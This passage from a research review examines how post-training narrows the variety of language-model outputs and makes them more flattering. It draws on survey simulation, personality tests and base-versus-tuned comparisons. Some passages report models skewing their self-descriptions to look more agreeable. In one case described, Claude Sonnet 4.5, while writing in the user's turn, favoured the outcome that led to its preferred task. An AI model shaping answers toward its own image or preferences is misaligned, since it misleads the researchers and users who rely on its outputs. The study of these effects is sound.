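A large α makes the exponent β/α small, which also flattens the reference model's own preferences, and those preferences keep nonsense rare. The best results came from values of α between the two extremes. The team trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared their method with DPO at raised temperature, a setting that flattens the choice of each successive word. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it beat every other sampling method they tried on six of the nine. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO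 model often reused the same name and the same family relationship. At a high temperature it drifted into fragments of computer code, while the model trained with the new method varied the names and stayed readable.

Those chat tests measured the variety of a model's replies but not their fidelity.

### Raters' taste for familiar wording

Suppose instead that raters have no view at all on whether Dana should be consoled. The range of replies may still narrow if they prefer whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people like text more when it is easy to process or resembles what they have seen before. They model the reward as

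r(y) = true usefulness + w log π_ref(y)

using the base model's probability for a reply as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this into the KL-penalised optimum raises the base model's distribution to a power:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

When several replies are equally useful, only the first factor makes their probabilities differ, and any positive w concentrates probability on the most common one. Many good answers are equally useful when the task is to write a joke or say what a customer might reply.

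Typicality bias shifts the distribution differently from a preference for politeness. If the exponent is 2 and all replies are equally useful, the base model's 20% accusing, 50% neutral and 30% polite replies become 11%, 66% and 24%. Neutral replies gain because they were the most common, and polite ones lose. With the persona prompt, accusing replies rise from 80% to 96%. Typicality bias alone would therefore make Dana's replies less varied but no less furious.

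To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct replies, raters tended to rate the more typical reply as more helpful. The estimated weight w was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

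The amount of narrowing this causes is less clear. The estimates use probabilities per word or word fragment, but the formula needs the probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. Some of the measured bias could also come from raters rewarding better prose, since two equally correct replies may differ in clarity, and a base model probably gives clear writing a higher probability. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but measuring its size in a real training run would require a separate experiment.

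### The mode-seeking explanation

Researchers often give a more technical reason for the loss of spread. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reasoning tasks, attributes it to the "mode-seeking behavior" of reverse KL divergence. A mode is a peak in a distribution. KL divergence isn't symmetrical, so there are two ways to fit a model q to a target p. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over what the model writes, so it penalizes the model for writing things the target makes unlikely, whereas forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the target, so it penalizes the model for leaving things out.

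The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over only one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both, including the low-probability region between them. The RLHF objective amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), a reverse KL, so it seems that training must pick one hump.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. A single bell curve can't have two humps, so its fit to a two-humped target is always a compromise. But a language model can give almost any probabilities to "accusing" and "polite", and when an exact match is possible, both divergences reach zero at the target. If π* has two humps, a perfectly trained model will too.

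The shape of π* depends on the rewards, the reference model and β, and it is often extremely narrow. For two replies that the reference model finds equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable. When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Lowering β therefore does not make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Tuning does not have to collapse the distribution, however. In the table above, the tuned model at β = 1 still has 1.21 of its original 1.49 bits.

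Li and colleagues' derivation supports this reading. They treat standard training as the case where the weight on entropy goes to zero, which shrinks the target to the single best-scoring answer. Training with forward KL would converge on the same answer. Their alternative method improves results on hard optimisation problems, but it both broadens the target and changes how the model is fitted to it, so the improvement can't show that the direction of the divergence was the problem.

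Papers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes collapse or prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under the penalty every option with some probability in the reference model keeps some probability afterwards, and concludes that the model can't collapse. But a reply that appears once in a million attempts still has some probability, and a survey of a thousand simulated passengers would almost certainly miss it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reward-maximising part of the objective, which the KL term only counteracts. That seems right as far as it goes, since without the penalty the optimum is to write only the highest-scoring reply. Slocum and colleagues' complaint is compatible with this, because the penalty preserves very little spread at the usual values of β.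 Raising β preserves more, but also ties the model more closely to the reference.

The exact optimum doesn't explain everything either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, so presumably a few settled on 2. The optimum can't explain those few, because equal rewards should have left the relative odds of the two numbers unchanged. Training on a limited number of samples must also cause some narrowing, perhaps because whichever answer happens to come up more often gets reinforced more often.

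Their fix gives a bonus to good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, just large enough to make every answer above a quality threshold equally probable at the optimum. In the number experiment, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Equal probabilities are ideal for generating a random number but less suited to simulating a population. If 30% of passengers strongly disagree that the airline was fair and 5% strongly agree, a model that gives the two answers equally often still gets the proportions wrong.

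### An assistant playing Dana

The calculations so far treat training as a reweighting of replies. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe it as a change of character. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They regard this account as useful but are unsure how complete it is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for this character as a region in a model's internal activations. Kang and colleagues' idea that post-training fixes the speaker is similar to the persona selection account.

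The account suggests that a chat model asked to be Dana still simulates the Assistant, who is now playing Dana. Some of the Assistant's manners would then come through, as a courteous actor's might when playing a bully.

The two accounts overlap considerably and can both be true. But the formula for the optimum applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't predict how the model will play an angry customer if training included few such requests. The persona account predicts that the Assistant's courtesy will carry over to the role even if no rater ever saw an angry customer. The persona account also has a different implication when raters reward faithful acting. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. By this analogy, training on requested hostility should produce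 a better actor without making the Assistant hostile.

If the courtesy belongs to the Assistant, it should fade when someone else is speaking. Some evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models mostly continue text outside a user–assistant dialogue as a base model would. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. *The Price of Format* (2025) finds that chat templates, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, considerably reduce the diversity of what tuned models write. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also compared it to a mirror, a currency and a shadow.

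The Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin toss decides whether the user will ask a harmless probability question (heads) or ask for help poisoning a city's water (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. When the model continued the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, it generally favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model stayed close to even. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. This could also affect a simulated customer, even when the model writes directly in the customer's turn.

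Both accounts predict the result of removing the chat template, so that test can't distinguish them. Raters judge replies in chat format, so a pure reweighting might also leave other text mostly unchanged. Kang and colleagues' comparison has a related limit, because the prompt format changed along with the training. They had base models continue a plain transcript as the human speaker, but gave tuned models a chat prompt asking them to continue as the user. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) partly addresses this by having a tuned model write the next message directly in the user's turn.

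A sharper test would keep the model in its ordinary assistant's turn and change only whether it plays Dana or writes a short story in which Dana sends the airline a letter. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which breaks models' internal activity into separate features, gives a reason to expect different results. It finds that the Assistant can reappear inside a persona the model is playing, but that the Assistant's core features are absent from characters in stories the model writes.

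The reweighting account predicts that, in each version, training should change the log-odds of an angry letter over a polite one by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the reward model penalises the angry letter equally in both versions, the shift from the base model should also be equal. If Dana is noticeably gentler in the role-play than in the story, after allowing for any difference already present in the base model, that would be evidence that an assistant is playing the part. The experiment needs a model whose developer has released the reference model and the reward model along with the finished assistant, and whose training came close enough to the optimum for the prediction to apply.

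## Testing questionnaire answers for lost spread and flattering self-description

Survey questions are the easiest place to look for tone shift and loss of spread, because respondents pick from a fixed list and published polls often give the percentage of people who chose each answer.

### The repeated-question test

Researchers who use silicon samples treat each call to the model as a random draw from the answers that people of a given description would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) question this assumption in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. An airline that wanted to simulate its survey on whether it treated passengers fairly could check the assumption as follows.

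1. Write personas in roughly the proportions found among real passengers.
2. Put the question to one persona 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and record how often each answer comes up. Do the same for several other personas and questions.
3. Collect one answer from each of at least 100 personas, pool the answers, and calculate the TVD from those of real passengers.
4. Repeat the comparison within each group that matters, such as business travellers.

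Ten repeats are too few. If one in ten people who fit the persona would answer differently from the rest, a model that simulates them accurately still has a 35% chance of giving the same answer in all ten calls. With fifty calls, that chance falls to 0.5%. The pooled comparison is noisy too. With 100 answers to a five-option question, even a perfect simulation would typically have a TVD of about 0.08 by chance.

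The description "a 34-year-old woman with a college degree who votes Democrat" fits many people who disagree with one another, and the model's answers should vary about as much as theirs do. Answers from a persona built from a long interview with one person should vary much less, because a real person asked the same question twice would probably give the same answer both times.

| One persona's repeated answers | Pooled answers | Likely fault |
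|---|---|---|
| Almost always the same | Miss answers that many people give | Loss of spread |
| Almost always the same | Match the human percentages | Each group has a single opinion |
| Varied | More favourable than people's | Tone shift |
| Varied, but alike for every persona | Any | The persona description has little effect |

The second row is easy to miss. Suppose half the passengers are business travellers, and 55% of them think the airline was fair, compared with 45% of everyone else. If every simulated business traveller calls it fair and every other simulated passenger calls it unfair, the total is still 50%, which is correct, and the pooled TVD is 0. But the airline would wrongly conclude that it had a serious problem with its non-business passengers, when the two groups differ by only 10 percentage points.

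Jang and colleagues ran the repeated-question test on GPT-4o, using 20 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and, for each question, five personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. Average entropy was 9% of the maximum. When the team pooled the answers of 100 personas to each of 100 questions, the average TVD from Pew's respondents was 0.46. It was about the same (0.48) when they drew the personas from the people who had answered each question, so the mix of personas did not explain the mismatch.

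Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran a smaller version of the test on newer models in their survey benchmark, *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They ran each prompt twice. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer 1.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 2.6%.

### A 70/30 request answered 100/0

A model may do badly on Pew questions because it is wrong about what Americans think. To rule out this explanation, Jang and colleagues stated the correct percentages in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for an even split between 1 and 5, with no 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1.

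The model can't remember its earlier calls, but it doesn't need to keep count. It only has to give A a probability of 70%, and the computer's random draw does the rest. In fact its log-odds for A over B were 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1. (Without the instruction they were 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the imbalance worse.)

Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Temperature divides the log-odds, so OpenAI's maximum setting of 2 would lower them from 14.75 to about 7.4, and B would still appear only once in roughly 1,600 calls. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17 (14.75 / ln(7/3)).

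Another idea is to have the model work through the draw in writing, by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if the number is below 0.7. GPT-4o followed these steps correctly, but it always answered A because every number it picked was between 0.23 and 0.65. Similarly, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it chose 37 in just over half.

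The team repeated the tests on five other models. GPT-5.4 came closest on the 70/30 request, giving the more likely answer 77% of the time in one run, though it did much worse on a target with two peaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the more likely answer every time. Across five models and five targets, the total variation distance (TVD) was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases.

### Which stages of training narrow the answers

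Jang and colleagues then compared three small base models with their tuned versions on five artificial targets.

| Model | Tuning, as publicly described | Base TVD | Tuned TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Includes RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SFT, no RLHF | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either. All three missed both of the harder five-answer targets by more than 0.20. The tuned Llama did better than its base on the 70/30 target (0.02 against 0.15), so tuning didn't make every result worse.

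Mistral's developers describe no RLHF stage, yet the model's answers narrowed more than Llama's did. Preference-based fine-tuning and the mathematics of reward and KL penalty therefore can't fully explain the lost spread. SFT may also narrow the distribution because its examples usually give one confident answer in one assistant's voice, though Jang and colleagues didn't test this. If preference-tuned models wrote some of Mistral's examples, raters' preferences could also have influenced its answers indirectly.

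OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, so the team could measure how TVD changed between stages. The average TVD was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and the last stage added 0.03. Because each stage started from the previous one's result, these figures don't measure the effect of applying DPO directly to a base model.

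The prompts are a possible confound. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so they received three worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat prompt, and chat templates are known to reduce variety. A further experiment avoids this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. The team subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's to isolate the update, then added back a fraction α of it:

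weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, SFT update only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The more of the update a model received, the further its answers were from the target, except that OLMo-2's answers barely moved at first. Applying more of the update than the released model received pushed the answers further still. The OLMo-2 update contains no preference training, so this is a second piece of evidence that imitation can narrow answers. The fully tuned Qwen scored 0.459 here and 0.540 with its normal chat prompt, which suggests that the chat format accounts for some of the original gap.

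Qwen2.5-Coder helps test whether more training of any kind would have had the same effect, because its developers continued training the same base model on trillions of further tokens (words or word fragments) that weren't instructions. Its TVD was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. All these comparisons use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and matched pairs of much larger models are harder to find.

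### Asking for the whole distribution

The tuned models still had information about the distributions they failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 answers, or for the probability of each answer, its average TVD on the artificial targets was 0.03. None of eight ways of asking for one answer at a time got below 0.43. The low distance isn't very surprising, because the prompt already contained the percentages. The 20 answers also came in almost the same order in every list, so they weren't random draws. The model seemed to have laid out a sequence with the right proportions.

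The Pew questions are a fairer test because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Asking the model once how the whole population would answer, without personas, reduced the average TVD from 0.46 to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, their TVD was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled personas. *Verbalized Sampling* by Zhang and colleagues proposes a very similar request, which scored 0.23.

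Pew publishes its results, so models may have been trained on some of them. The method could do worse on a population that nobody has surveyed, and there is no way to check without human data. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, show that consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. They asked nine models for the probability that a traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations soon stabilised, but the answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes than within any one model when the description of the traveller changed, so the models can't all be right.

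A single estimate for a whole population also doesn't help a researcher who needs an answer from each simulated person, for instance because that person will go on to do something else. For this case, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt, with each call using one of 36 combinations of option order, question wording and position of the persona description, chosen at random. This reduced the average TVD on the Pew questions by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls.

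Changing the order and wording produced nearly all of the gain in variation. Changing the spaces and punctuation did almost nothing, and raising the temperature to 1.5 added about 15% as much. Some of the added variation also matched real differences between the parties. The difference between Democratic and Republican personas had the same direction as the real difference on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

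The method relies on models changing their answers when the options are reordered, though this is a defect, since the order shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order changed about 10% of Sonnet 4.6's and Haiku 4.5's answers on the American survey, and 14% and 23% on a cross-cultural one. The method also doesn't suit researchers who want to know how people respond to a particular wording, since they can't randomise it.

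A third option is to ask for each persona's probabilities and let an ordinary random number generator pick the answer. Chen and colleagues tested only the first step, asking for probabilities. On the American survey, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answer distributions, where 0 means identical, from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. Small models did not reliably follow the format, and 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies on the cross-cultural survey were unusable. All three methods leave the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning on survey data.

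### Groups that differ too much

A model's overall percentages can improve while its individual answers are still wrong. Chen and colleagues' benchmark uses ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter. They compared two Claude and two Llama models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic profile. On the American questions, the table was right 59% of the time, and no model was more accurate. On the world survey, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table's.

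An airline with survey data on similar passengers would therefore predict individuals at least as well with a spreadsheet as with a model. A model could still be useful for new questions, which have no lookup table, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models.

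Loss of spread partly explains why the simulation exaggerates differences between groups. If every member of each group gives the same answer, group membership explains all the variation in answers. In the airline example, type of travel explains 1% of the variation among real passengers and 100% among simulated ones. But asking for probabilities, which restores variation within groups, didn't remove the exaggeration. On the world survey, group membership typically explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in Sonnet 4.6's answers than in real people's, with either kind of prompt. On the American survey, this excess rose from 8 points to 10 when the prompt asked for probabilities. The model seems to exaggerate how groups differ even apart from the loss of spread, and the repeated-question test can't detect this.

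This matters to anyone who uses a simulation to decide whom to target. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6's single answers to identify the group that held an attitude most strongly, they got the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The larger models were no more reliable than the smaller ones.

When models imitate individuals, the error can be in the opposite direction. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as that person. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale, and reading the posts didn't consistently improve their answers. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because a label such as "conservative" gives the model a stereotype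 to follow, while posts leave it to guess, and the safest guess is near the middle.

### Personality tests and the wish to look good

Researchers can measure tone with a questionnaire on which one end of each scale is more flattering than the other. The usual choice is a test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). People generally like to score high on the first four and low on the last.

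Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality test in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, it scored 3.64 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.87 for neuroticism. When it saw 20 at a time, it scored 4.41 and 2.02. Across the test's five traits, the average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations.

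GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain this shift toward flattering answers, because rewording the items so that agreement counted the other way halved it but didn't eliminate it.

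In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), one of the researchers, Johannes Eichstaedt, suggested that RLHF had contributed to the models' flattering self-descriptions, while his colleague Aadesh Salecha thought it hard to blame any one phase of training. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared base models with post-trained ones. The post-trained models scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and a full one lower on neuroticism, and their scores varied less on five of the six traits measured, all except agreeableness. This suggests that post-training plays a part, but the comparison doesn't separate SFT from preference training.

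Newer models have much the same profile as older ones. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. GPT-3.5, which is several years older, scored 4.24 and 1.96.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 personas with known traits, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, all nine models shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, by amounts similar to those seen in people given the same instruction. This shift measures how easily the answers can move, not how much a model flatters itself unprompted.

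As a remedy, they also propose having the model choose which of two similarly flattering statements better describes the persona, instead of rating statements one by one. Significant shifts then remained in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait. The new format recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less accurately, but for most models the correlation stayed above 0.5.

More flattering answers can also be more realistic. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models to answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their answers indicated better health or habits when they were given a whole questionnaire than when they were given each question alone. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, which is closer to the general population average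 of about 3. The answers to isolated questions may partly reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, and O'Malley cautions that a longer prompt could have effects besides revealing the test. On alcohol, GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when it was given the full questionnaire.

Results also depend on the choice of test. Almost all the models in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) scored high for neuroticism on a different personality inventory. To check whether simulated patients are too cheerful, a researcher should therefore give them the questionnaire that the real patients completed, in the same format, and compare the scores.

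Even then, the result may not carry over to conversation. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight models' questionnaire scores with the probabilities they gave to different replies to everyday messages. Earlier work with human raters had linked each reply to particular traits and values. A model's traits ranked in similar order on two personality questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the replies was only 0.11 to 0.26. Demographic personas changed the questionnaire answers in line with differences between groups of people, but Song and colleagues found no such change in the replies. A simulated customer could therefore describe herself as short-tempered on a questionnaire and still reply patiently to an airline.

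## Choosing between a base model and a post-trained one

If post-training makes simulated people too agreeable and too alike, the obvious remedy is to use the base model. Three large comparisons of base and post-trained models seem to disagree about whether this helps. In the first, base models predicted people better almost every time. In the second, post-trained models took the top sixteen places in a ranking of 45. In the third, each kind of model was better at a different task. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do and how they obtained the answers.

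### Predicting each person's next response

Binz, Akata and colleagues built the largest of the three datasets, Psych-201, for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, the participant sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers give a model the transcript and record the probability it gave to each key the person pressed.

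The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over responses, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. Lower is better. Suppose an airline offers passengers a voucher and 60% refuse it. A model that gives refusal a probability of 60% scores 0.67 on average. A model that gives it 95% scores 1.23, because it gives acceptance only 5% when 40% of passengers accept. Both models make refusal the likelier choice, so both would be right 60% of the time if scored only on that prediction. The score therefore penalises a model for understating the variation in responses, even when it predicts the majority choice correctly.

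Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models nearly always scored worse than the base models they were built from. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and with normally distributed scores, a d of 0.11 means that a score drawn at random from the post-trained model would be worse than one drawn from the base model about 53% of the time. But some people and trials are much harder to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation, so even a consistent loss can produce a small d. The loss also differed between fields, and was largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language.

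The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved over this period, so each new post-trained model isn't necessarily worse at predicting people than the last.

Binz and colleagues argue that reduced randomness, as in the voucher example, can't explain the whole loss. If post-training only raised the probability of a model's most likely response, that response would stay the same and the model's accuracy would be equal or higher. But in experiments with a fixed set of choices, accuracy fell as well, so post-training must also have changed which response was most likely, at least some of the time. The test doesn't show how much of the loss each change accounts for.

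The chat format doesn't explain the post-trained models' worse results either. These models did even worse with their own chat templates, so the main results use plain transcripts for every model.

Adding personal details barely improved prediction. The team put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a diagnosis or questionnaire answers. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, and it was no better in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. This may be because the transcript already included the participant's earlier responses, which may be more informative than a list of traits. A silicon sample has no earlier responses, so descriptions may still be useful there.

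### Predicting the percentages

SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, instead measures how closely a model can match the percentage of a group that chose each answer. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8 out of 100. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9, and ten models scored below 0, which is worse than guessing that every answer was equally popular.

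To isolate the effect of post-training, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalised entropy (entropy divided by its maximum). Where people nearly all agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Beyond that, tuning lowered the score.

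A normalised entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two answers. In the invented airline survey, the passengers' answers are spread over five options and have a normalised entropy of 0.92, which is in the range where tuning tends to hurt.

The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.942 for averages over groups of questions, but individual questions are much less predictable. A regression on single questions that also included the model and the dataset explained only about 17% of the variation in error, so a researcher can't tell from one survey item's entropy which model will do better on it.

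Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to split the effect of tuning on scores into two parts. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of a model's answers by 0.11, and lower entropy was associated with lower scores, which accounted for an average loss of 1.74 points. The other effects of tuning added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The researchers suggest that the 6.46-point gain reflects a better understanding of instructions and personas.

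The 6.46 points also include whatever a model gains from the way the team asked for answers. For base models, the team took the probabilities of the answer letters directly. For tuned models, they asked for written percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. The gain from asking for percentages is probably large, because when the team used the letter probabilities of tuned models instead, every one they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero.

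The scores for OLMo-2 at each stage of training avoid part of this problem, since all three tuned versions gave their answers in writing.

| OLMo-2 | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score rose from SFT to DPO by 30 points in the 13B model and by 8.5 in the 32B model, but fell by 8 in the smallest. Preference-based fine-tuning can evidently improve a model's written estimates of what people think, although it narrowed the range of single answers from the small OLMo-2 model that Jang and colleagues tested.

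Even the best models often did worse than guessing that every answer was equally common on some subjects, including a test of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and a survey of belief in conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues connect this with training that discourages such views, which is plausible. But their breakdown by dataset covers only the five best models, all of them post-trained, so it doesn't show whether base models would do better. The same models also failed to predict how funny people find jokes, which is harder to explain by this kind of training.

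### Emulating people and estimating a population

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues proposed in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) that much of the conflict in this field comes from treating two tasks as one. In *emulation*, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what percentage of people would give each answer. An airline could ask a model to answer as Dana and then as 99 other passengers, or ask it once what percentage of passengers would give each answer.

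They tested both tasks on three pairs of models, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. For emulation, the base model continued an interview transcript that stopped after "PARTICIPANT:". To emulate a Democrat, they added an earlier question about politics and the answer "I am a Democrat". They told the post-trained model to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model gave 100 free-text answers per question, and a language model matched them to Pew's four options. The table shows the average TVD from the real respondents, over the general public and six groups.

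| Models | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better emulators in every pair and for every group. The post-trained models were better estimators except at 7B, where the two were nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only on estimation, had the best estimation result, 0.142.

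A guess that every answer is equally common would have scored 0.271, so by this measure the base models' emulation was hardly better. Their advantage was clearer on Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the misplaced answers are. The base models scored 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for the even guess. They often missed the exact answer but chose one next to it.

Even with the temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety, the post-trained models' answers to a question shared far more wording than the base models' did. The two kinds of model received different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. In a second test on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, Grief-Albert and colleagues instead measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The base models did better at every size, though the largest was only slightly better than a uniform guess.

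Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Errors of this size would turn the 10-point gap between business travellers and other passengers into about 7 points with a base model and about 20 with a post-trained one. The base models were also more accurate about which groups resemble each other.

### Why the comparisons seem to disagree

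SimBench had base models emulate and post-trained models estimate. It counts as emulation to take the probability a base model gives each answer letter, because a researcher would get the same figures by sampling single answers indefinitely. The same comparison in the table above is between the first column of figures and the last. The post-trained model does better at 14B and 32B, and the base model does better at 7B. SimBench shows the same pattern in Qwen2.5, where the base model is slightly ahead at 7B and the post-trained model is well ahead from 14B upwards. Psych-201, by contrast, reads both kinds of model in the same way and scores them on individual responses, which is close to emulation, and finds that base models do better.

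Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single post-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its answers covered only two airports when they prompted it 300 times to name one destination for a traveller, but it assigned probabilities to 35 airports when they prompted it once for a probability distribution over destinations.

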